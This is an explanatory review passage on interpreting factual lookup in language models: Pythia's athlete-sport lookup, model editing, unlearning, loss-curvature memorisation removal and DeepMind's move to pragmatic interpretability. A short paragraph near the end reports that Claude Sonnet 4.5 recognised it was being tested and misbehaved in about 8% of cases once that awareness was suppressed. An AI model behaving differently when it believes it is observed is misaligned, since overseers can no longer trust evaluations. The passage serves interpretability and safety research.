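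Guo and colleagues argue that output-based selection has failed because it targets the components that extract a fact and not those that look it up. To check this, they used general facts from the CounterFact dataset to train masks that set about 6 million weights to zero. The masks for attribution patching removed 0.60% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.12% of those in the lookup MLPs, which fits the explanation. For causal tracing, the figures were 0.11% for the extraction heads, 0.15% for the extraction MLPs and 0.13% for the lookup MLPs, and these differences are too small to support the explanation.

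### A louder fact

Dearnaley proposed finding where Pythia stores a fact by changing one athlete's sport and retraining the model's lookup layers. Attention would stay frozen, and famous athletes would appear more often in the retraining list, as they do in the original training text. Repeating the edit several times would show whether the same weights change each time. Dearnaley also suggested changing an unrelated fact about the same athlete, such as his jersey number. If his sport and number depended on the same neurons, that would be evidence for a neuron that recognises the person.

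Nanda replied that the proposal resembles ROME, an editing method that in his view inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones" and perhaps suppresses them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the project page for ROME, describes an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, where the key stands for a subject and the value for what the model knows about it. ROME writes a new pair into one layer by changing its weight matrix W to

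W′ = W + u wᵀ

The vector w responds strongly to the chosen subject's key and weakly to other keys, and u changes the layer's output for that subject. ROME changes only one MLP layer, although causal tracing usually attributes a fact to several consecutive layers, as *But is it really in Rome?* points out.

Suppose five layers each add 1 point to "basketball" for Michael Jordan. An edit makes one of them add 6 points to "football" instead. The model now answers "football", by 6 points to 4, but four layers still contain the old fact. Someone who assumed the fact was stored in the changed weights would miss those four layers.

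The same could have happened in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. They trained all the lookup layers together, and nothing in their loss prevents one layer from cancelling what another still writes. The probes cannot rule this out, because they show only the sport with the highest score. In the example, a probe would output "football" and would not show the 4 points for basketball. The retraining test is more informative, because retraining could have revived a suppressed fact and mostly did not, but the test used only 20 training steps.

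In general, a successful edit is also poor evidence of location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that success does not show whether the chosen component was necessary or the best one to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple edit worked much better at these heads than at random ones, but when they optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well. They then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these, none of which had stood out in the probes, each worked as well as training all the heads' output weights.

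Truthfulness is a broad behaviour that a model may be able to change in many ways, so the result may not apply to one athlete's sport. Guo and colleagues also compared optimised edits at several locations and found large differences in the multiple-choice tests, so this objection does not undermine their claim that the lookup layers are a good place to edit. But single-step detokenization, hash and lookup, and a gradual build-up of a "plays basketball" direction all predict that retraining these layers can change the sport, so the result does not favour any of them.

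### Facts planted in known weights

Later work has tested the general idea, but not on athletes. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store the facts, to avoid uncertainty about where the facts were stored. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

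They then applied three existing unlearning methods to half the groups and measured whether each method changed the weights that stored the target information more than other weights. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the method that forgot best, scored only 0.515. It stopped the model from giving the addresses, but its changes were not concentrated in the weights that stored them, which is in line with Nanda's objection.

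Boglioni and colleagues also gave a simple method the list of correct weights. It scored 0.915 and removed the information slightly better than SimNPO, with less damage to the model's general abilities. When they retrained the models on the details of other invented people and asked for each forgotten email address 200 times, the model treated with this method leaked the fewest addresses. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO prevented leaks equally well.

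The simple method had no information about how the weights encode an address, so knowing where a fact is stored can be enough to remove it. But the location here was a list of individual weights, whereas the Pythia study identified only whole layers. A method that changed exactly the right layers but treated all their weights alike would still score about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also caution that ordinary training may not store memories in such confined places.

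An edit damages other facts more when their representations overlap more with the target's. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Unlearning did less harm to the knowledge meant to be kept in models that represented it more separately from the knowledge being removed. If athletes share neurons, as superposition implies, an editor cannot tell from the right layer alone how many other athletes an edit will affect.

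### Weight directions that few texts need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) studied memorisation without choosing any facts in advance. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights stops the model reproducing the exact wording.

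Averaging the curvature over many passages reverses this. Suppose that one direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 for each of 10,000 passages. Another is used to recite a single passage and has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the grammar direction but 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the recitation direction. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove much memorised text and do little harm to whatever the model needs for many passages.

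Computing the curvature for all combinations of weights would be impractical, so Merullo and colleagues estimated it separately for each weight matrix W. Let a be the matrix's input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. From about 20 million tokens, they calculated the averages of a aᵀ and g gᵀ. If vⱼ and uᵢ are the eigenvectors of these two averages, with eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ, the matrix is a sum of components:

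W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢ μⱼ. It is low if inputs rarely point along vⱼ or if the loss hardly depends on the output along uᵢ. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this for two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

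The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, the model still completed 60% of the quotations. The curvature method edits the weights without such examples, but Merullo and colleagues used some to choose which layers to edit.

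Facts were less affected than memorised passages. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, it fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%, so the edit mainly harmed recall from the weights rather than the ability to answer questions. Across the tests of factual recall, the model kept 74 to 86% of its original accuracy, compared with 95 to 106% in logical reasoning. The edit harmed recall of rarer kinds of facts most. Accuracy fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. This fits the averaging argument, since a fact that few texts mention contributes little to the average curvature.

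The only sports benchmark tests whether the model can tell if sentences about sport are plausible. Its accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 83.2% after the edit. Guessing would score about 50%, and judging plausibility is different from naming an athlete's sport, so the result is only weak evidence that facts about athletes' sports survive. If OLMo looks up sports in its early layers, as Pythia does, it would make sense for them to survive, because the edit begins at layer 23 of 32.

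Nanda's objection applies differently to this method. The edit does not train the model towards a new answer, so it cannot teach the model a stronger fact that overrides the old one. But the model may still store a fact that it can no longer express. Layers 23 to 25 could store the answers to the failed questions, or they could help to extract answers found by earlier layers. Accuracy would drop in the same way in either case. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

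Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the shared low curvature as a recognisable sign of memorised text, wherever in the model that text is stored. This links memorisation to directions in the weights rather than to particular layers, and it gives some control over how much the model recites. It doesn't explain how those directions turn a name into a fact. Neurons that recognise individual athletes and neurons that look up athletes' codes would both matter to few passages, so low curvature cannot distinguish between them.

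## Can a lookup table be explained mechanistically?

Researchers have located the sports lookup in Pythia, and others have imitated or edited similar lookups, but nobody has explained how the neurons turn a name into a sport. After trying and failing to do so, Google DeepMind's team argued that if a model can only memorise a set of facts, the layers that look them up may contain no meaningful steps between the name and the answer, in which case better tools would not help.

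### The argument from pure memorisation

The researchers describe fact lookup as a function that takes an entity and returns one or more facts about it, such as an athlete's sport and team. A task is pure memorisation if known examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how often each answer occurs (the base rates). For example, knowing that LeBron James played for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

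A microfeature is a property of one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", is shared by many examples and could help with new ones if it is relevant to the task. The terms come from an analogy with statistical physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives only measurable quantities such as pressure and temperature.

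Google DeepMind's team illustrates the difference with red and blue points on a plane. In one set, the points have random positions and colours, so a network has to memorise each point's colour. In the other, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and the cluster determines the colour. Cluster membership is a macrofeature that predicts the colour of a new point. The random set's only relevant macrofeature is the colour itself, which is what the network has to predict.

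The argument has three steps:

1. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures. If it had one, the feature would help with new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
2. The intermediate states of a network that does the task can therefore contain only irrelevant macrofeatures and mixtures of microfeatures. Pythia does have irrelevant macrofeatures. The residual stream carries "first name is George" past the lookup layers, for example, but this does not determine the sport.
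3. A circuit-style explanation breaks a computation down into simple operations on intermediate states that have a meaning of their own. Arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures have no such meaning, so the only explanation left is to write out the whole table of inputs and outputs.

To show what a mixture of microfeatures looks like, the team describes a hypothetical neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge:

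3 · is_LeBron_James + 1 · is_Aaron_Judge + …

For LeBron James, the first feature is 1 and all others are 0, so the formula gives 3. It is exactly right for every athlete because it simply lists the neuron's outputs. Any function f on a finite set of inputs x₁, x₂, … can take this form:

f(x) = Σ f(xᵢ) · [x = xᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if x is the input xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Adding neurons together just adds their tables. Suppose a second neuron outputs 0 for James and 2 for Judge, and the model subtracts it from the first to decide between basketball and baseball:

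| | LeBron James | Aaron Judge |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 3 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 2 |
| First minus second | 3 | −1 |

A positive result means basketball and a negative result means baseball. Both answers are right, although neither neuron represents anything. Training only had to find tables whose weighted sum favours the right sport for each athlete.

Any network can be described this way, including one that generalises. For example, each neuron in a network that recognises handwritten digits could be described by a table of its outputs on the 70,000 images of MNIST, a standard collection. But such a neuron might respond to vertical edges on the left of the image. That description is much shorter than the table and also predicts the neuron's response to new images. Google DeepMind's team claims that neurons that only memorise have no better description than the table.

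### How pure is the sports task?

The sports task does not quite meet the definition, because some surnames alone give a clue to the sport. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, since adding "s" usually works but a learner has to memorise exceptions such as "children". A network may represent the macrofeatures behind such rules, so it makes sense to look for them and apply the argument only to the exceptions.

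For athletes, the rules seem to replace only a small part of the memorisation. The linear probe on the summed name tokens was right only about 50% of the time. With three equally common sports, each answer contains log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. If the name tokens gave every athlete's true sport a probability of 50% and the other two sports 25% each, 1.5 bits would remain to be memorised, only about 5% less. If instead a quarter of the names revealed the sport and the rest gave no information about it, the accuracy would also be 50%, but there would be 25% less to memorise. A non-linear rule could replace more of the memorisation than a linear probe detects, but Nanda and colleagues think no such rule comes near the model's accuracy, and these figures make that plausible.

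Other kinds of fact may be more or less pure. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 facts of ten kinds at 40 stages in the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It classes seven kinds as location-based, such as the country of a city, although this group also includes the sports of 12 athletes. The other three kinds have people's names as answers, such as the author of a book. The model first reached 80% accuracy on the location-based facts after about 104 billion tokens of training, and on the name-based facts after about 293 billion. Athletes' sports were among the facts it learned fastest.

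Rules of thumb could explain part of this difference. The name of a city often suggests a language and therefore a country, while the title of a novel hardly ever suggests its author. But there are other explanations. In the text collection that Hakimi and colleagues searched, the subjects and answers of the location-based facts appeared about 92,000 times each on average, compared with 2,000 times for the name-based facts. They also point out that there are more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more names to choose from. The 12 athletes share only four sports, which makes lucky guesses easy. The study shows that some kinds of fact are easier to learn, but because it doesn't test how well a surname alone predicts the sport, it doesn't show that rules of thumb are what make sports easier.

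Links between facts are a bigger problem for the argument. The researchers give the example of a set of points with both a colour and a shape, where blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. A new point's position doesn't indicate either property, but its shape nearly determines its colour. Facts about athletes have similar links, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. An early layer could look up an athlete's team, and a later one could infer the sport from it. "Plays for the Chicago Bulls" would then be a meaningful intermediate state, even though researchers would have no reason to expect it from the list of names and sports.

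The argument sets aside features that follow from the answer, such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6 feet 8 inches". This exclusion does not cover an athlete's team, because the model could look up the team first and infer the sport from it. However, evidence from Pythia does not favour this route. If the model inferred Michael Jordan's sport from his team, neurons that help it recall the Bulls should also help it recall basketball. But the neurons' effects on the two facts were barely correlated, at least for this one very famous athlete.

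A commenter on the overview of the Pythia study suggested that models may also link facts through coincidences, as people do with mnemonics. Someone learning base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, has to remember that "VA==" stands for "T". They might notice that VA and T together spell VAT, value added tax, and recall the letter through the tax. Such a link would give the model a meaningful intermediate step in recalling a memorised fact. But it would help with only that one fact, so researchers would need a separate explanation for each. The commenter proposed trying to extract such mnemonics from language models but had no evidence that models use them.

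### Structure without meaningful features

Even when a task is pure memorisation, a network can store the table in a simple structure, as hand-built toy networks show. Bushnaq's selector network, for example, stores an entirely random table, yet a few sentences can explain what each neuron does and why the answer is right. The lack of relevant macrofeatures therefore does not mean that writing out the table is the only possible explanation.

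There is still no particular reason to expect a readable arrangement. Nanda and colleagues describe training as a giant exercise in curve fitting that probably has many dense, unreadable solutions. They also note that a giant lookup table has a high minimum description length, so even its shortest complete description is long. This suggests that a network needs many weights to store the table, but not that those weights must be hard to understand.

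Google DeepMind's team gives one example of structure without meaningful features. A trained network might resemble a model produced by bagging, which trains many classifiers on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. Each neuron would be a weak classifier, only slightly better than chance, and the neurons' errors would be unrelated.

Suppose there are only two sports and each neuron votes for the right one for 51% of athletes. Among 10,000 neurons, the right sport leads by 200 votes on average, with a typical random variation of about 100, so it wins for about 98% of athletes. With 1,000 neurons, it would win for only about 74%. Each neuron would represent only a weak and arbitrary preference, but the explanation would still predict the effects of removing neurons. Removing any one would make almost no difference, and removing a random half of the 10,000 would lower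 accuracy to about 92%.

The simplest version of the bagging explanation does not fit Pythia well. Bagged classifiers work separately, but Pythia's lookup layers depend on one another, and the baseball neuron in layer 5 is far better than chance. A modified version might fit, such as one in which some neurons are strong and others combine the votes of earlier layers.

That flexibility is the team's main worry about this approach. When they refuted single-step detokenization, they found many similar hypotheses that the evidence did not rule out, often harder to test. They see no efficient way to search through them. They also doubt that an explanation without meaningful intermediate states would be useful. This doubt seems too strong, since anyone who wants to remove a fact would benefit from knowing roughly how many neurons it depends on.

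The team also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions estimate how much each training text contributed to a given output. For a network trained directly on a table of facts, the result would be trivial, because the relevant text is the entry for that fact. A language model learned its facts while learning to predict ordinary text, so the result could be more informative. For instance, reports of George Brett's home runs might have contributed more to the model's answer than sentences that state his sport. This would explain where the model got the fact, but not how its weights store it.

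### 2,400 bits and 260 million weights

The Pythia experiments are also limited evidence that the lookup has no structure, because the team examined so few facts. The 1,500 athletes' sports contain at most about 2,400 bits, and fewer if some sports are more common than others. The five MLP layers have about 50,000 neurons and 260 million weights, or about 21 neurons and more than 100,000 weights per bit. Nanda and colleagues call the problem "fairly under-determined" and list this as a weakness of their analysis.

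A huge number of different networks would give the same 1,500 answers, so researchers cannot identify the mechanism from the answers alone. They can read Pythia's weights, but they still need to decide which description of those weights is correct, and a flexible description can fit by chance, as an overfitted probe can.

When a network generalises, researchers can test an explanation on new inputs. This is harder with memorised facts, because an invented athlete has no correct sport. But the network still scores every sport for an invented name, and a good explanation should predict those scores. The team measured the non-linear excess on roughly 10,000 name combinations, each with a score for every sport. These scores give researchers far more to test against than 1,500 correct answers, so the shortage of data depends partly on which tests they choose.

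The small sample could also hide structure. Nanda and colleagues expect Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts, of which athletes' sports are a small part. A neuron that is active for LeBron James and Aaron Judge but not for Babe Ruth looks arbitrary in a list of names and sports. Adding birth years might show that it responds to people who became famous after 2000. The researchers argue that missing such features does no harm if they are irrelevant to the sport. This is reasonable for features the model only passes along, but not for facts it might use to work out the sport, such as the athlete's team.

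The best reply to the claim that the sample was too small comes from toy networks, which avoid that problem. In unpublished experiments, the DeepMind team trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. Nanda and colleagues report that these networks were no easier to interpret, with no internal sparsity and no meaningful intermediate states. But the team told a commenter only that the results had all been negative, so others cannot check how thoroughly it searched.

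### Should researchers skip the lookup?

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a closed module. Researchers would study which facts the module writes at the end of a name and how later layers use them, but not how the module looks them up. Researchers already treat the embedding table this way, studying what a token's vector represents but not how the table produces it, because the table only stores a vector for each token.

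The comparison works less well for names. The embedding table has only about 50,000 entries, but 2.5 billion pairs of tokens are possible, so a table of all the pairs would have more rows than the five layers have weights. Nanda and colleagues avoid this by limiting the table to the names of known people and things. This table is much shorter, but it can't be used to predict what the module does with an unknown name, which matters for explaining why models invent facts about people who weren't in their training data.

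They also argue that researchers lose little by treating the module as a black box, because the early layers hardly depend on the text before the name and so can do little except look up facts about that name. The bare-name test supports this for the athletes' sports, but in ordinary text the early layers depend somewhat on earlier words, and MLP 1 seems to affect how strongly later heads attend to a name.

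A closed module makes it harder to be sure that one has found all the facts it contains. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem and suggest replacing the module's output with only the known facts, then measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text returns. This test would detect a large gap but could easily miss a rare fact, because a fact that matters in one text out of a million hardly changes average performance. Missing a rare fact would probably not matter in a study of how models answer trivia questions, but it could in a search for one dangerous piece of knowledge.

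In a comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan agreed that memorisation is a strong reason for pessimism about explaining whole models. He gave the example of canary strings, random sequences that people put into documents to detect later whether a model trained on them. Some models can recite these strings, which have no macrofeatures because they are random. Chan hopes that no "interesting" thinking depends largely on memorisation that researchers cannot interpret. If so, they might understand a dangerous capability by finding the circuits that use facts, without knowing how the model retrieves those facts or even what all of them are.

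Chan compares this hope to an older distinction between a system's top-level reasoning and the reasoning inside its parts. In his example, a search through possible moves and training by self-play explain most of the performance of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, even if nobody understands its neural networks in detail. Designers of a language model don't write a comparable outer program, so researchers would first have to find the top-level reasoning inside the network. The hope would fail if a model stored whole plans or procedures as memorised sequences, because the memorised content itself would then be the dangerous part. Chan presents the idea as a hope, and the sports experiments do not test it.

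Linsefors and Bushnaq are less willing to leave the lookup unexplained. They expect much of the information in a language model's weights to be memorised facts rather than general circuits. Interpretability aims to divide a model into parts whose tasks people can understand, and Linsefors and Bushnaq think many of those tasks will be lookups. Researchers who don't know what a lookup looks like in the weights may be unable to separate it from everything else. For example, an MLP layer could contain both a table of athletes and a general rule of grammar, and anyone looking for the rule would have to recognise the table to ignore it.

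This is a good reason to study lookups even if the facts are uninteresting, but its strength depends on how much of a model is memorised, which Linsefors and Bushnaq have not measured. They also do not assume a clean boundary between facts and circuits. Their position allows using the closed module for some purposes. A researcher can ignore how the model found "plays basketball" when studying how it uses that fact at the end of the prompt, but not when trying to explain the weights of layer 4.

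### From the failed lookup to pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda, who led the Pythia study, reviewed it around December 2024 in a comment on the team's post. He still considered the idea good but the results fairly negative. He had largely concluded that this kind of problem is "cursed" and that researchers should try other approaches, such as transcoders. The results also contributed to his loss of confidence in ambitious interpretability, a change he thinks improved his later research.

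He was more positive about the methods. He said the study was among those on factual recall that he trusts most, though he admitted he was biased. He thought two of its techniques would be useful elsewhere: probes that show whether a layer introduces information or amplifies it, and probes made from a model's own weights. But he had seen little work that built on the study, and he thought the study had taken much too long. Transcoders have since made recall in another model easier to interpret, though the lookup itself was still the messiest part.

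Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes how the whole team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests that should show whether a method helps with the real goal. Nanda had already described his own change of mind in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025.

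The reasons for the move go well beyond the work on athletes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites rapid progress in AI and disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, on which the team spent much of 2024. The team had improved how accurately autoencoders reconstruct a model's vectors, but found it hard to tell how useful a given level of accuracy was. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The Pythia study contributed to Nanda's own doubts, but it was not the cause of the team's decision.

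The new approach resembles the advice not to study how the lookup works internally. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the example of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal vectors that represented this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers needed to know what the direction represents and what happens without it, but not how the model computes it.

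Some readers objected to the change. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team says that ambitious reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and does not claim that it is useless or should stop. Its claim is about what more researchers should do now, so some could keep studying lookups without contradicting it.

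### What the failure shows about full reverse engineering

Several researchers spent a combined six to seven months of full-time work on the sports task without finding the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues came to suspect that it may be fundamentally uninterpretable, but say they are far from ruling out an explanation. The argument from pure memorisation makes their suspicion reasonable but does not prove it. The task gives no reason to expect a readable arrangement, though one is possible.

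Whether a lookup table can be fully reverse engineered depends largely on what counts as an explanation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, the aim is to "completely specify a neural network's computation", potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. Ordinary programs often contain tables. A program that looks up "Michael Jordan" in a list and returns "basketball" is easy to understand, even though no rule connects the two. By this standard, a complete list of the facts in layers 2 to 6 could be an acceptable part of the explanation. It would still be difficult to make sure that the list is complete and to account for what the layers do with names that are not on it.

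If an explanation must also show how the weights implement the list, the sports lookup is a real obstacle. The same problem would probably arise with every other large set of memorised facts, so it would affect much of the model. Nanda and colleagues therefore treat their failure as meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse engineering everything.

The sports result is much weaker evidence about computations that follow rules. The sports task had almost no pattern for training to exploit or for researchers to find. In addition problems, however, a network can use the same few steps for many pairs of numbers. An explanation of those steps can be much shorter than a list of sums, and researchers can test it on sums they did not use to find it.
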